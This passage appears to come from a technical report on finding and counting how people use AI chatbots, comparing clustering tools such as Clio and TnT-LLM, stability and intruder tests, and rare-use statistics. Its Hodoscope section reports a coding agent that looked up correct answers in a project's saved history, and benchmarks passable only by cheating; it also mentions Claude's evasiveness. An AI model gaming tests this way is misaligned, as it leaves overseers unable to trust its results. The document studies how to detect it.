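In Clio, a language model names the groups only after k-means has formed them. Löwe and Silcock describe several methods that instead have a model read some of the texts, propose categories with written definitions, and then sort all the texts into them. TopicGPT, for example, reads texts one at a time and adds a topic when nothing on its list fits. It stops after 200 texts without a new topic, so it could easily stop before reaching a rare use.

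Löwe and Silcock argue that such methods generalise poorly because their programmers fixed the order of steps and the rules for merging and splitting in advance. In their own method, a language model called the orchestrator selects which of five specialised agents to run next, based on the progress so far.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Proposer | Reads a random sample and drafts categories. Usually six or seven work in parallel, each with different instructions, such as to split finely or to group by action. |
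| Synthesizer | Merges the drafts into one taxonomy and marks categories that appeared in only one draft as less certain. |
| Auditor | Tries to place texts that no agent has seen yet, rating each fit from 1 to 5 or answering "none". |
| Investigator | Searches the texts to settle a specific doubt, then recommends merging, splitting, adding, removing or rewriting categories, or no change. |
| Critic | Checks the whole taxonomy for overlaps, gaps, uneven detail, unclear boundaries, poor definitions and the wrong number of categories. |

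The loop ends when the critic has no serious objections, more than 85% of the audited texts fit a category, and every category has an average rating of at least 4. It also ends if the last two or three actions brought no improvement. A cheaper model then sorts every text using the finished definitions.

One change the loop made closely resembles discovering a missing use. The texts were 3,080 questions to an online bank, and the first taxonomy had categories for forgotten PINs, blocked PINs and PINs for new cards. None covered customers who had a working PIN and wanted a different one. The auditor could place their questions only with ratings of 2 or 3 and noted the gap. The investigator searched the texts, found 40 such questions and recommended a new category. The final category contained 34 questions, and people had also labelled all of them as requests to change a PIN.

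### How well it recovers human categories

Löwe and Silcock tested the method on seven public datasets that people had already sorted. They scored it mainly with the adjusted Rand index, which compares the method's clusters with the human labels on whether each pair of texts belongs together. Like κ, it corrects for chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The numbers in brackets below are how many clusters each method found when the number was not set in advance.

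| Texts | Human categories | k-means, told the number | Agentic, told the number | BERTopic, not told | Agentic, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking questions | 77 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.60 (90) | 0.66 (72) |
| Assistant requests, some out of scope | 150 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.26 (166) | 0.33 (177) |
| Voice requests by intent | 60 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.43 (67) | 0.70 (57) |
| Voice requests by domain | 18 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.27 (67) | 0.59 (16) |
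| Reddit comments by emotion | 27 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 (429) | 0.08 (22) |
| Discussion-group posts | 20 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.17 (272) | 0.53 (18) |
| Forum question titles | 121 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.17 (70) | 0.18 (35) |

When given the correct number of groups, the agentic method scored 47% higher on average than k-means, the strongest earlier method. The last column matters more for discovery because a provider doesn't know how many uses its users have. There the method still beat BERTopic on every dataset, but it found only 35 groups in the forum titles, where people had found 121. Merging small groups into bigger ones can hide the rare uses that discovery is meant to find.

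The refinement loop improved these scores less than its design suggests. In a version where the method was given a target range for the number of categories, removing the auditor, investigator and critic lowered the average score by only 0.01, because the first taxonomy was already good. The loop helped more when the first taxonomy was poor. When each proposer read half as many texts, the initial number of categories was much further from the human number, and the loop corrected most of the difference.

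Löwe and Silcock also published one complete taxonomy, which grouped voice requests into 20 clusters. People had sorted the same requests into 18 domains. The taxonomy split three of these domains. "Play", for instance, became music, games, and radio with podcasts and audiobooks. It also merged some domains. Merging smart-home commands with volume controls was reasonable, but merging takeaway orders with recommendations for places to go was less so. A catch-all cluster for small talk included requests such as "i need a cup of coffee", which people had filed under smart-home devices because a coffee machine would handle it.

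The method was instructed to stay within about 20% of the human number, so it means little that 20 is close to 18. The divisions are more informative. They lower the score, but an analyst might well prefer a list that separates games from music.

### The "none" option and rare uses

Both the auditor and the final classifier can answer "none" when no category fits. The assistant requests in the table include 1,000 that are out of scope, meaning they belong to none of the 150 categories. In one run, the classifier correctly answered "none" for 891 of these and wrongly did so for 96 of the 4,500 ordinary requests. In another run, the loop added categories to cover the out-of-scope requests, such as general knowledge and household how-to, and 711 of the 1,000 ended up in some category.

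The second run scored much worse because those requests have no category in the human labels. But a provider looking for unlisted uses would want the second run's behaviour. The first run's behaviour is better for measuring known uses, since it keeps unfamiliar requests out of their totals. Löwe and Silcock had told the orchestrator that some texts in this dataset would fit no category, so the results don't show how it would behave without that hint.

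Rare uses are a harder test. The forum titles included 19 about a blockchain called EOSIO and 15 about another called Tezos, each a little under 0.5% of the total, or about as common as the court papers. The first taxonomy had a category for each. But repeated audits found only one to four examples, so the investigator concluded that the categories were too small and merged them with a larger one for Ethereum. Both groups were real, but they looked even smaller than they were because fewer than half of their titles named the blockchain.

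Clustering can sometimes recover categories of that size. Each of the 150 assistant categories made up only about 0.5% of its dataset, and with a target range the method recovered them well, with an average score of 0.89 excluding out-of-scope requests. But those categories were all about equally small, whereas in an assistant's traffic some uses would be 20 times as common as court papers.

The sampling also makes rare uses harder to find. The agents read only samples of a fixed size, so the cost doesn't rise with the amount of traffic. At ordinary prices, their work cost about $38 per dataset when they had no target number. But each proposer reads several hundred short texts or only a few dozen long ones. If seven proposers read 50 full conversations each, together they would expect to see about two that involve court papers, with a 17% chance of seeing none. If they instead read 400 one-sentence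 summaries each, of the kind Clio produces, they would expect to see about 14. That is enough for a proposer to notice a pattern, but the provider would first have to pay for the summaries.

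## How far cluster results can be trusted

Suppose the provider's clustering run produces a group of 1,400 conversations named "explain eviction notices". Before writing new safety tests for this use, the provider should check whether the group is an accident of that run and how much similar traffic lies outside it. If the run had produced no such group, the provider would need to know whether its absence is evidence that such conversations are rare.

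### Anthropic's tests of Clio

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's stages by hand. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main problem was with long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes left out requests. Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these mistakes were subtle, such as a stock analysis request placed in a cluster about business case studies. The cluster names were accurate for 99% of clusters from ordinary traffic and 96% of those from traffic that safety systems had flagged.

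These are good results, but they measure only the precision of the clusters. A reader of the eviction cluster can confirm that 97% of it concerns evictions, but can't see the eviction notices that ended up in other clusters. The cluster would pass this review even if it contained only a third of the eviction notices.

Anthropic's researchers also tested Clio on conversations with known topics. They wrote 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower topics within each and write 19,476 conversations about them, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the topics. The researchers then gave it the list of 20 broad topics, and it assigned each cluster to the best match. This put 94% of conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On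 a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 concerning topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attributed the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the synthetic conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the topics.

The 94% result shows that Clio's clusters rarely mixed broad topics, but not that Clio would discover an unknown use, because the researchers supplied the true topics at the step where Clio would have had to discover them. Each topic also made up about 5% of the data, ten times the share of the court papers. Claude both wrote and summarised the conversations, which probably made the task easier than it would be with real traffic.

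The researchers did run Clio on the same conversations without the list, but judged the results only by inspection. Most top-level groups were sensible. For example, most software questions went into a group about software development. But a large share of questions about geopolitics went into "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", and most discussions of books were split between a group about literature and one about global issues in politics, culture and society. An analyst who read only the top level could have missed or underestimated topics that each made up about 5% of the data.

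### Whether the same clusters come back

K-means starts from random points, so one simple check is to run it again and compare the results. The adjusted Rand index, the pair-by-pair measure that Löwe and Silcock used to compare clusters with human labels, works equally well for comparing two runs. *Do Waders, Swimmers, and Divers Exist?* (2026), a study of how visitors move around theme parks, gives the full formula, which amounts to:

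index = (pairs together in both runs − pairs expected by chance) / (average number of pairs together per run − pairs expected by chance)

The number of pairs expected to share a cluster in both runs by chance is the number that share one in the first run, times the number that share one in the second, divided by the number of all possible pairs.

The seven texts from the k-means example make 21 pairs. With two clusters, {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12, 20}, nine pairs share a cluster. If a second run gives the text at 20 its own cluster, six pairs share a cluster, and all six also did in the first run. The number expected to share a cluster in both runs by chance is 9 × 6 / 21, or about 2.57. The index is therefore (6 − 2.57) / (7.5 − 2.57), or about 0.70, although only one text moved.

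Published results for k-means on real text are not much higher than that. *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) clustered online comments into 21 groups from ten random starts, and the index between runs averaged 0.741. With groups of roughly equal size, about a quarter of the pairs that one run put together were separated in another. The paper also set aside seven of the 21 clusters, a third of the total, as noise or low signal.

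Cluster results depend on the rule for what counts as the same thing, as well as on the random start. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) covers 618 reports of errors in AI-written clinical notes, many of them repeats. When a language model grouped reports that a single correction would fix, it found about 265 distinct errors. Grouping the reports by how similar their descriptions were, without a model, gave between 352 and 529, depending on how a repeat was defined.

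Having a language model do the grouping doesn't remove the problem. In *AgentGrad* (2026), a model grouped the same feedback on prompts five times, and the index was 0.515 on one dataset and 0.412 on another. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight models the same 100 customer comments up to ten times each and asked questions such as what the top five reasons for the feedback were. They measured how far the answers differed with what they call theme churn:

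theme churn = 1 − 2 × matching themes / total themes in the two answers

Two lists of five themes that share two have a churn of 0.6 (1 − 4/10). Churn was 0.616 for the most stable model and 0.877 for the least stable, so two lists of five would typically have shared about two themes at best and fewer than one at worst.

Those figures probably exaggerate the instability that matters for discovery. The models were asked for only the top few themes, so a theme that slipped from fifth place to sixth would drop off the list even if the model had found it both times. The figures also depend on how similar two names must be to count as the same theme. When Bagal and colleagues repeated the test with different similarity thresholds, the churn of the most stable model ranged from 0.357 to 0.812. Even at 0.357, about a third of the themes would change between runs on identical data.

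A system that looked up themes from a stored taxonomy had a churn between 0 and 0.148. That stability is useful for a monthly report, but Bagal and colleagues point out that rebuilding the taxonomy could bring the instability back.

It isn't clear how stability depends on the number of clusters. In *Clozing the Gap* (2026), which clustered a language model's representations of words, agreement between runs fell as the number of clusters rose. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) found that stability for short texts changed little beyond ten clusters, whether the researchers changed the random seed or left out a fifth of the data. A provider would do best to test stability on its own traffic, at the number of clusters it plans to use.

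A cluster that appears in every run may still not be real, because a method can make the same mistake every time. For example, if the facet question makes court papers look like leases, every run will group them with leases. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested an older kind of topic model on artificial texts whose true topics were known. In most settings, the results of repeated runs were more like each other than like the true topics.

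An index for the whole sample also changes very little when a rare use is clustered differently. Suppose a run divides a million conversations into 1,000 equal clusters, five of which hold the court papers. If a second run scattered those 5,000 conversations over the other clusters and changed nothing else, the index would still be about 0.99. The provider should therefore measure stability for the cluster it cares about, using the method from the theme-park study. That study clustered 1,000 random subsamples, each containing 80% of the data, and counted how often each pair of items ended up together when both were in the subsample. If pairs from the eviction cluster stay together in 95% of runs, the group doesn't depend on one particular random start. If the figure is 30%, somebody should read the conversations before reporting the group as a use.

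### Whether people can see what a cluster has in common

In an intruder test, a judge sees several conversations from one cluster and one from another, and tries to pick the one that doesn't belong. If judges can't do this, the cluster has no recognisable theme.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) ran the test on topics from people's chats with AI companions, using five summaries from a topic and one intruder. Human annotators found the intruder 93.3% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. They found it 96.7% and 97.6% of the time on two related sets of topics.

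The choice of intruder makes a considerable difference. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 as the judge, with four real members and one intruder in each test. The model identified the intruder 94.6% of the time when the members were typical of their cluster and the intruder came from a random one. With random members and an intruder from the closest cluster, it succeeded 72.4% of the time. The harder version is more relevant to the court papers, because the provider needs to know whether the distinction between court summonses and landlords' warning letters is meaningful.

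Scores on this test mean little without the size of the clusters, as Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALLIOPE*, a Google paper on a method for finding topics in private conversations. Members of a large cluster tend to be less alike, which makes the intruder harder to spot. A provider could therefore raise its score by splitting the court papers into 50 small clusters, though this would make the overall use harder to see.

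Cohen and colleagues also tested the cluster descriptions. They gave the judge, again a language model, several descriptions and five conversations from one of the clusters, and asked it to pick the description that fit. CALLIOPE and Urania, another privacy-protecting method, did about equally well on the intruder test, but CALLIOPE did much better on this one. A coherent cluster can evidently still have a poor description, which matters a great deal for discovery because the description is often all the analyst reads.

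Using a language model as the judge is inexpensive, but it seems to work worst on clusters that fit no existing category, which matter most for discovery. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) compared people with a panel of eight model judges on clusters of possible disinformation. Overall agreement was moderate (κ between 0.53 and 0.64). But in one run, people had marked 76 clusters as relevant but outside the listed categories, and the panel was unanimous on only 12 of them. When the judges did agree that a cluster belonged outside the list, people usually agreed too. A provider could reasonably use such a panel to decide which clusters to read first, but would miss most of the new ones if it read only those the panel agreed on.

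Models can also report patterns that don't exist. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) tested methods for finding patterns in how AI models behave. Many of the methods that relied on language models did poorly on false discovery rate, the share of reported patterns that are false. The paper warns that a system may mistake a few striking examples for a pattern. A model that reads three conversations about custody at Christmas might likewise report a seasonal trend.

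### Planting a made-up use

None of these tests shows whether the pipeline would find a use that nobody had thought of. The provider can test this by inventing a use. It might write conversations in which people ask for help with the forms for an imaginary licence to keep otters. It would mix 5,000 of them into a sample of a million conversations, then 500, then 50, and ask analysts who don't know what to look for to list the uses they find. Repeating this with other invented uses would show roughly how common a use has to be before the pipeline finds it.

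The planted conversations have to be as untidy as real ones. If a model writes all of them in the same style, they will cluster because of the style. Some should be in other languages, some should contain a pasted form, and some should mention otters only in passing. A few of the invented uses should involve new words, because Cohen and colleagues describe embedding-based clustering as weak on topics that emerged after the embedding model's training. To avoid synthetic text, the provider could take a real use, such as wedding speeches, and remove conversations until it is as rare as the court papers. The provider should not tell the analysts which use it chose.

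*Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) proposes planting artificial patterns in a collection of texts to test whether an AI agent can discover them, but does not run the test. Nobody seems to have published such a test for chat traffic either. The closest equivalent is in *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), which uses known problems to test a tool of the same name for finding misbehaviour by AI agents. In one of these problems, a coding agent had looked up the correct answers in a project's saved history in 79 of its 4,006 actions (2.0%). The researchers used the tool blind and found the cluster of lookups within minutes.

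Hodoscope summarises and embeds each action, then looks for kinds of action that are more common in one group than in others, for example by comparing one model with four others on the same tasks. Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions, on average, a reviewer would have to read to reach the first real case of misbehaviour.

| Test | Hodoscope | Density-based clustering | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
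| Commit0, a coding benchmark | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, tasks that can be passed only by cheating | 4 | 20 | 91 |
| The agent that looked up answers | 3 | 87 | 29 |

In the last test, a reviewer using the clustering method would have done worse than one who read actions at random. So clustering may not help with a particular rare behaviour, even one with a 2% share, four times that of the court papers.

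Hodoscope did much better, but it only finds differences between groups. A provider could use it to compare this month with last month, or one country with another. It would miss tenants bringing court papers to a chatbot if they had done so at the same rate everywhere for years. The test also covered agents' actions, which are more uniform than people's reasons for using a chatbot, so the results may not apply to chatbot conversations.

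### Why a cluster's size is not a rate

Even when a cluster is real, the number of conversations in it can be a poor estimate of how common the use is. The table shows three invented runs on the same million conversations, 5,000 of which are about court papers. Each run hides clusters with too few accounts.

| Run | Largest court-papers cluster | All visible court-papers clusters | Real court papers in those clusters |
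|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clusters, first random start | 1,400 | 3,400 | 3,300 |
| 1,000 clusters, second random start | 2,600 | 4,100 | 3,350 |
| 10,000 clusters | 240 | 3,250 | 3,150 |

The true prevalence is 0.5%, but an estimate from the largest cluster would be 0.14%, 0.26% or 0.024%, depending on the run. If the provider had used the first run for March and the second for April, it would have reported 86% growth in traffic that hadn't changed. The usual margin of error would not have revealed the problem, because for 1,400 conversations in a random sample of a million it is only about 73 either way. It accounts for chance in which conversations were sampled, but not for where the algorithm drew the cluster boundaries.

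Adding up all the relevant clusters helps, but the analyst first has to find them. Tamkin and colleagues note that several of Clio's clusters may describe the same behaviour. In the second run, a cluster called "custody and family law" might contain court papers along with 750 conversations about divorce in general. Leaving it out would lose those court papers, while including it would make the use look bigger than in the first run, even though the two runs captured almost the same number of court papers. In the third run, more than 1,000 court papers are missing because their clusters were too small to show.

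The number of clusters depends partly on the method. Löwe and Silcock tested methods that set the number of clusters automatically, using one set of forum titles that people had sorted into 121 groups. The results ranged from 30 to 2,764 clusters.

Privacy protection can change the counts as well as hide clusters. The private version of CALLIOPE builds its topics from keywords, adds random noise to each keyword's count, and drops keywords that fall below a threshold. Any topic sizes it publishes also include noise. The noise and threshold matter little for a use with 50,000 conversations, but they could remove every keyword specific to a rare use.

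Bagal and colleagues measured how much counts vary when a theme does reappear. With 1,000 comments and the same model, the two counts differed by an average of 24% of the larger one. The difference was zero for the system with a stored taxonomy, which had already assigned comments to themes.

In principle, the provider could correct a cluster's size with the formula used earlier for the "expressing" label, which multiplies the measured share by precision and divides by sensitivity. For the first run, this gives 0.34% × 0.97 / 0.66, or 0.5%. The provider can easily estimate the precision by reading a sample of the visible clusters. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it depends on the 1,700 court papers scattered among the other 996,600 conversations, and somebody who read 1,000 of those conversations would expect to find about two. Once the provider knows the use exists, it can write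 a definition, train or prompt a classifier to recognise it, and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction as it would for any other category.

### What a run that finds nothing shows

A use that makes up 1 in 100,000 conversations would account for about ten conversations in a sample of a million, though by chance the number could easily be 4 or 17. In the set-up that Tamkin and colleagues used to estimate Clio's cost, the average cluster held 100 conversations. Even if all ten were in one such cluster, they would make up only a tenth of it. The model that names the cluster would receive about five of them among its 50 sample summaries, and the name would almost certainly describe the other 90 conversations.

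A larger sample would help only if the number of clusters grew with it. To fill one average cluster with this use, the provider would need ten million conversations and 100,000 clusters. The run would be affordable, at about $4,900 in Clio's 2024 prices, but somebody would then have to notice one cluster among 100,000. Topic models and embedding-based clustering also tend to overlook rare themes because frequent ones dominate, according to *Constrained Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Guided Topic Modeling of Minority Topics* (2025).

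Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio "cannot conclusively prove the absence of certain patterns or behaviors". Errors in the pipeline could hide a pattern, and so could people trying to avoid detection.

Statisticians have a standard way to interpret a count of zero, called the rule of three. If a use has prevalence p, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

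largest plausible prevalence = 3 / n

If a person carefully reads 3,000 random conversations and finds no court papers, the provider can be 95% confident that court papers appear in fewer than 0.1% of conversations. The reading would take about six working days at a minute each.

This rule assumes that the method would recognise even one example of a use, so it doesn't apply to clustering. A clustering run misses a use that has ten examples, and quite possibly one that has several hundred spread over other clusters. If a run on a million conversations doesn't show a use, that use could still make up more than 3 in a million.

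Planted uses allow a more realistic limit. Suppose the provider plants 30 made-up uses, with 500 conversations each, in a sample of a million, and its analysts find all 30. By the rule of three, the pipeline could still miss up to 3/30, or 10%, of uses like these. If a run on real traffic then shows no court papers, that is fairly good evidence that they make up less than 0.05% of traffic, a limit almost 170 times as high as 3 in a million. Even this limit is too low if real court papers are harder to group than the planted conversations were.

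The rule of three also applies to one use at a time. Thousands of unlisted uses could each be too rare to find and still add up to a substantial part of the traffic. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for estimating that total in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good-Turing estimate is:

share of traffic in unseen categories = categories seen exactly once / conversations read

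Suppose someone reads 1,000 random conversations, writes down the specific purpose of each, and ends up with 240 purposes, 60 of which appeared only once. Dividing 60 by 1,000 gives an estimate that 6% of traffic has purposes that did not appear in the sample. If the person reads another 100 conversations, about six should have a purpose that isn't on the list.

This works because 60 of the 1,000 conversations had a purpose that appeared in none of the other 999. A conversation drawn at random from the sample therefore had a 6% chance of having a purpose not seen in the others, and the next conversation from the same traffic should have about the same chance.

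The method assumes that the conversations are independent random draws from traffic that isn't changing. If one person contributed 20 of the 1,000, those 20 are weaker evidence about everyone else than 20 from different people would be. The method also assumes that the reader can reliably tell whether two conversations have the same purpose, which is harder to satisfy. A reader who writes "explain an eviction summons from Ohio" will produce far more purposes that appear once than a reader who writes "explain a legal document", so the estimate will be higher for the same traffic. Inconsistent naming can also raise the estimate. If a language model does the reading and wrongly gives each of 20 conversations with familiar purposes a unique one, the estimate goes from 6% to about 8%.

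The provider also cannot tell from the 6% what the unseen uses are or how many there are. They could be 60 uses at 0.1% each, most of which would soon appear in a larger sample, or 6,000 uses at 0.001% each, most of which would stay hidden even if the provider clustered a million conversations. The provider cannot calculate the estimate from Clio's published clusters either, because categories seen exactly once never appear in them. K-means groups unique conversations with their neighbours, and the privacy minimum removes any cluster that contains only one conversation.

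## Designs that combine the two

A provider can combine a fixed taxonomy with clustering, using one method to find the court papers and the other to count them. Several published systems work roughly this way. They differ mainly in the order of the steps and in which conversations each step processes.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover, then freeze | A sample of conversations | A written taxonomy and a cheap classifier | Uses too rare for the sample, or newer than it, get no category |
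| Find and count on separate data | Conversations from two sets of users | Categories from one set, rates from the other | A small discovery set misses more uses |
| Filter, then cluster | Traffic and a broad classifier | Detailed clusters in one area | Uses outside the filter stay unseen |
| Run both and compare | The same conversations, classified and clustered | Clusters where the results disagree | Errors common to both look like agreement |
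| Standard list beside clusters | Traffic and a list from outside the company | Comparable rates and detailed descriptions | The two sets of results may not fit together |
| Mixed tree | Text patterns, embeddings and definitions | One tree of categories | Lower levels can't undo a mistake near the top |

### Discover categories, then freeze them

In *TnT-LLM*, Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a taxonomy of conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot, and then trained small classifiers to apply it. They sampled 1,000 conversations a week for ten weeks in 2023. After they removed personal details and discarded conversations with harmful content, 9,592 remained.

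A model first summarised each conversation in about 20 words. It then drafted a taxonomy from 200 summaries and revised it repeatedly, each time reading another 200 and listing what the current draft handled badly. The researchers asked for ten user intents and, separately, 25 subjects. They ran the process ten times, had a model choose the best result, and lightly edited the wording. GPT-4 then labelled a second, larger sample of about 48,000 conversations. The researchers used most of those labels to train small embedding-based classifiers, which can label all the traffic at far lower cost than GPT-4.

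To test the labels, four of the researchers labelled 400 English conversations by hand.

| | 10 intents | 25 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| κ between two people, on average | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| κ between GPT-4 and the people's agreed label | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4's labels that matched the agreed label | 65.5% | 63.8% |
| A small classifier's labels that matched it | 65.8% | 64.0% |

The small classifier did as well as GPT-4, within a margin of error of almost five percentage points. But the labels from both differed from human labels about a third of the time, so raw shares from either would need correcting. GPT-4's reported κ for subjects is higher than its raw agreement, which is impossible if both figures describe the same set of labels.

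On a larger test in many languages, the small classifier matched GPT-4's intent labels for 76% of English conversations and 73% of non-English ones. With a different embedding model, it matched 75% and 62%. A provider whose users bring court papers in many languages would therefore have to choose its embedding model carefully.

The taxonomy covered more than 99.5% of conversations, meaning that GPT-4 put them in a named category rather than "other". This doesn't show that the list was complete, because a model can usually find some broad category for a conversation. The court papers make up 0.5% of traffic, so GPT-4 could have put them all in a named category and coverage would still have been above 99.5%.

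Conversations about court papers would also have been hard to discover. The researchers used 60% of the sample to write the taxonomy, or about 29 batches of 200 summaries, and each batch would have contained one such conversation on average. A model limited to 25 subjects would be unlikely to create a category for a single summary. The content filter could also have removed some of these conversations, such as those about restraining orders that describe violence.

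*Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies* warns of another danger when a model both writes a taxonomy and applies it. Nobody outside the process has validated the categories, and the two steps can reinforce each other's errors. For example, a model that mistakes summonses for ordinary letters may write a category for letters and then confidently put summonses in it. The paper proposes having human experts and assessors check the categories. Microsoft's *Semantic Telemetry* describes a simpler version of the design, in which a language model directly applies the finished taxonomy to Copilot in Bing chats.

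### Learning categories from another product's traffic

In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied M365 Copilot Chat, the chatbot that comes with Microsoft's office software. They ran the TnT-LLM procedure on WildChat rather than on their own product's traffic, then merged the resulting categories with a list from product managers. They also used WildChat examples to refine the classifier's prompt. Using WildChat suited the study's privacy rules, which kept people from reading any M365 conversations.

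GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 175,274 user messages from one week in February 2026. Almost 60% were requests for information or for help improving a text, and about 8% were ambiguous or fitted no other category. Because the taxonomy was fixed, the researchers could track its categories over time. Between June and September 2025, requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of messages, while requests to improve a text rose from under 22% to 28.5%.

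Counts and colleagues give no accuracy figure for these labels in describing their method. Even a good score on WildChat would be weak evidence of accuracy on M365 messages, since people use the two products for very different requests. Only a little over 2% of M365 messages were for entertainment or casual conversation. Tamkin and colleagues report that WildChat contains many requests to write prompts for image generators.

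Categories that only another product's users need are fairly harmless because they stay almost empty, but missing categories do more damage. M365 Copilot can search a company's files, emails and meeting transcripts, and questions about the user's own company made up about a third of its information-seeking messages. The chatbot behind WildChat presumably had no such access, so the category for these questions probably came from the product managers. The merged list covers what WildChat's users did and what Microsoft's staff expected. It would miss a use that is unique to M365 and that nobody at Microsoft expected, which is the kind of use discovery is meant to find.

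Microsoft could check for such uses by clustering the roughly 14,000 messages (8%) that fitted no category. That would still miss any uses the classifier had put in a familiar category. Running the discovery step on a sample of M365 traffic, with the same privacy protections, would be more thorough.

### Find categories in one group of users and count them in another

A developer that finds a category and measures it in the same conversations will tend to overestimate how common it is. Suppose an assistant has 100 rare uses, each with a true prevalence of 0.2%. An analyst reads 1,000 conversations and creates a category for any use that appears at least five times. Each use should appear twice on average, but about five of the 100 will reach the threshold by chance. Those five will average 5.4 appearances, so the analyst will estimate their prevalence at 0.54%, nearly three times the true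 figure. When the analyst counts them again in next month's conversations, the estimate will probably fall to around 0.2%, even though actual use hasn't changed.

This bias is small for a use with thousands of examples. The 5,000 court-papers conversations in a sample of a million could easily have been 3% more or fewer by chance, but not three times as many. Even then, an analyst who writes a definition after reading a cluster will fit it to those conversations, so a classifier tested on the same conversations will look more accurate than it is.

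Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, set some participants aside to avoid this. Their preprint, since revised with data up to September 2026, describes a pilot of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs or used to employ three of the authors. Their categories describe the chatbot's therapeutic techniques rather than what users wanted, but a provider could apply the same procedure to uses.

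The researchers had transcripts from 286 participants and developed the categories from the 606 conversations of 50 participants drawn at random. A model listed everything the chatbot did in each conversation, producing 37,453 phrases, 98% of them unique. Clustering summaries of whole conversations had not worked, because five of the eight clusters were variations on greeting, reflecting and asking questions. The researchers therefore clustered the phrases into 70 groups and had a model draft a taxonomy from them, using the TnT-LLM procedure.

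Each batch of 200 phrases was drawn evenly from all 70 groups, so a rare technique with its own group appeared as often as a common one. This could also help with rare uses, but only if clustering had already given them their own groups.

The final list had ten techniques, a category for greetings and other non-clinical talk, and "none of the above". The researchers divided the 50 participants' conversations into segments of six chatbot turns and trained a classifier for each technique on them. They then calibrated the classifiers on segments from other participants using isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an estimate of how often segments with similar scores contain the technique. They checked the results on segments they had not used for calibration.

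| Technique | Share of segments before calibration | After calibration | Share observed in the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding and calming exercises | 27.8% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| Encouraging the user to seek support | 34.9% | 14.8% | 15.8% |
| Planning activities | 45.3% | 36.0% | 33.8% |
| Imagery and metaphor | 37.4% | 25.0% | 15.6% |

Before calibration, the classifiers overstated the share of grounding exercises more than threefold, mainly because the training method gave extra weight to rare techniques. Calibration fixed most errors but left imagery and metaphor more than nine points too high. Three clinicians reviewed only 55 segments, so the "observed" shares probably come from a language model's labels. A majority of the clinicians agreed with the classifiers on 41 of the 44 segments labeled as containing a technique and on all 11 labeled as containing none.

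The separation between the two groups was also incomplete. Withholding 50 of 286 people leaves 236, but the main table of techniques covers 284. The researchers say they scored each of the 50 with classifiers trained on other people's conversations, which changed average scores by at most 0.006. This doesn't remove the bias from using those people's conversations to choose the categories. That bias is probably tiny here because even the rarest technique appeared in about 6% of segments.

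A provider that copies this design should divide its data by user, as Hull and colleagues did. If the same tenant's conversations were in both halves, her way of describing her summons would help the classifier recognise her. The provider should also set aside data from many more than 50 people, because a use that 2% of people have would be missing from 36% of random groups of 50.

### Filter with a classifier, then cluster inside the filter

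A classifier can also choose which conversations to cluster. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. The company had tested for risks but knew it couldn't anticipate them all. According to Tamkin and colleagues, staff had Claude identify conversations in which it had operated a computer, then ran Clio on a large sample of them. They used the clusters to refine safety measures and act against accounts that broke the rules.

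Anthropic did something similar in the months before the 2024 US elections. Claude picked out conversations about US politics, voting and democratic participation, Clio clustered them, and safety staff reviewed the clusters. Many were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Others led to further Clio runs, and authorised staff read some conversations. In some cases, Anthropic removed accounts. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

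Filtering conversations first lets clustering separate them in much finer detail. Suppose the provider in the court-papers example filters for conversations about official documents. The filter selects 30,000 of its million conversations, including 4,500 of the 5,000 about court papers. Court papers then make up 15% of the sample instead of 0.5%. If the provider divides the sample into 100 clusters of about 300 conversations each, court papers could fill 15 of them. Dividing the whole million into clusters that small would take more than 3,000 clusters.

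Clustering can't recover the other 500 court-papers conversations, and they are unlikely to be typical. They may include photographs of documents, or messages from people who describe a hearing without mentioning any papers. An election filter could have the same problem. Somebody might ask for hundreds of invented local people, each with hobbies and a friendly writing style, planning to use them later to spread political messages. If none of the requests mentioned politics, the filter would probably miss them all.

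So the filter should be broad. False positives do little harm because clustering will usually group them separately. The election filter seems to have been fairly broad, since one of the resulting clusters was about academic data analysis. The provider can also cluster a sample of the rejected conversations to check whether the filter missed anything relevant.

Filtering by topic requires some idea of what to look for. The computer-use filter needed less prior knowledge because it selected conversations by what Claude was doing rather than by what people wanted. A provider can filter this way whenever it launches a feature, since anything people do with a new feature may be a new use. It can also cluster the residual category, where court papers made up about a fifth of the conversations in the earlier example.

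### Run both methods and study where they disagree

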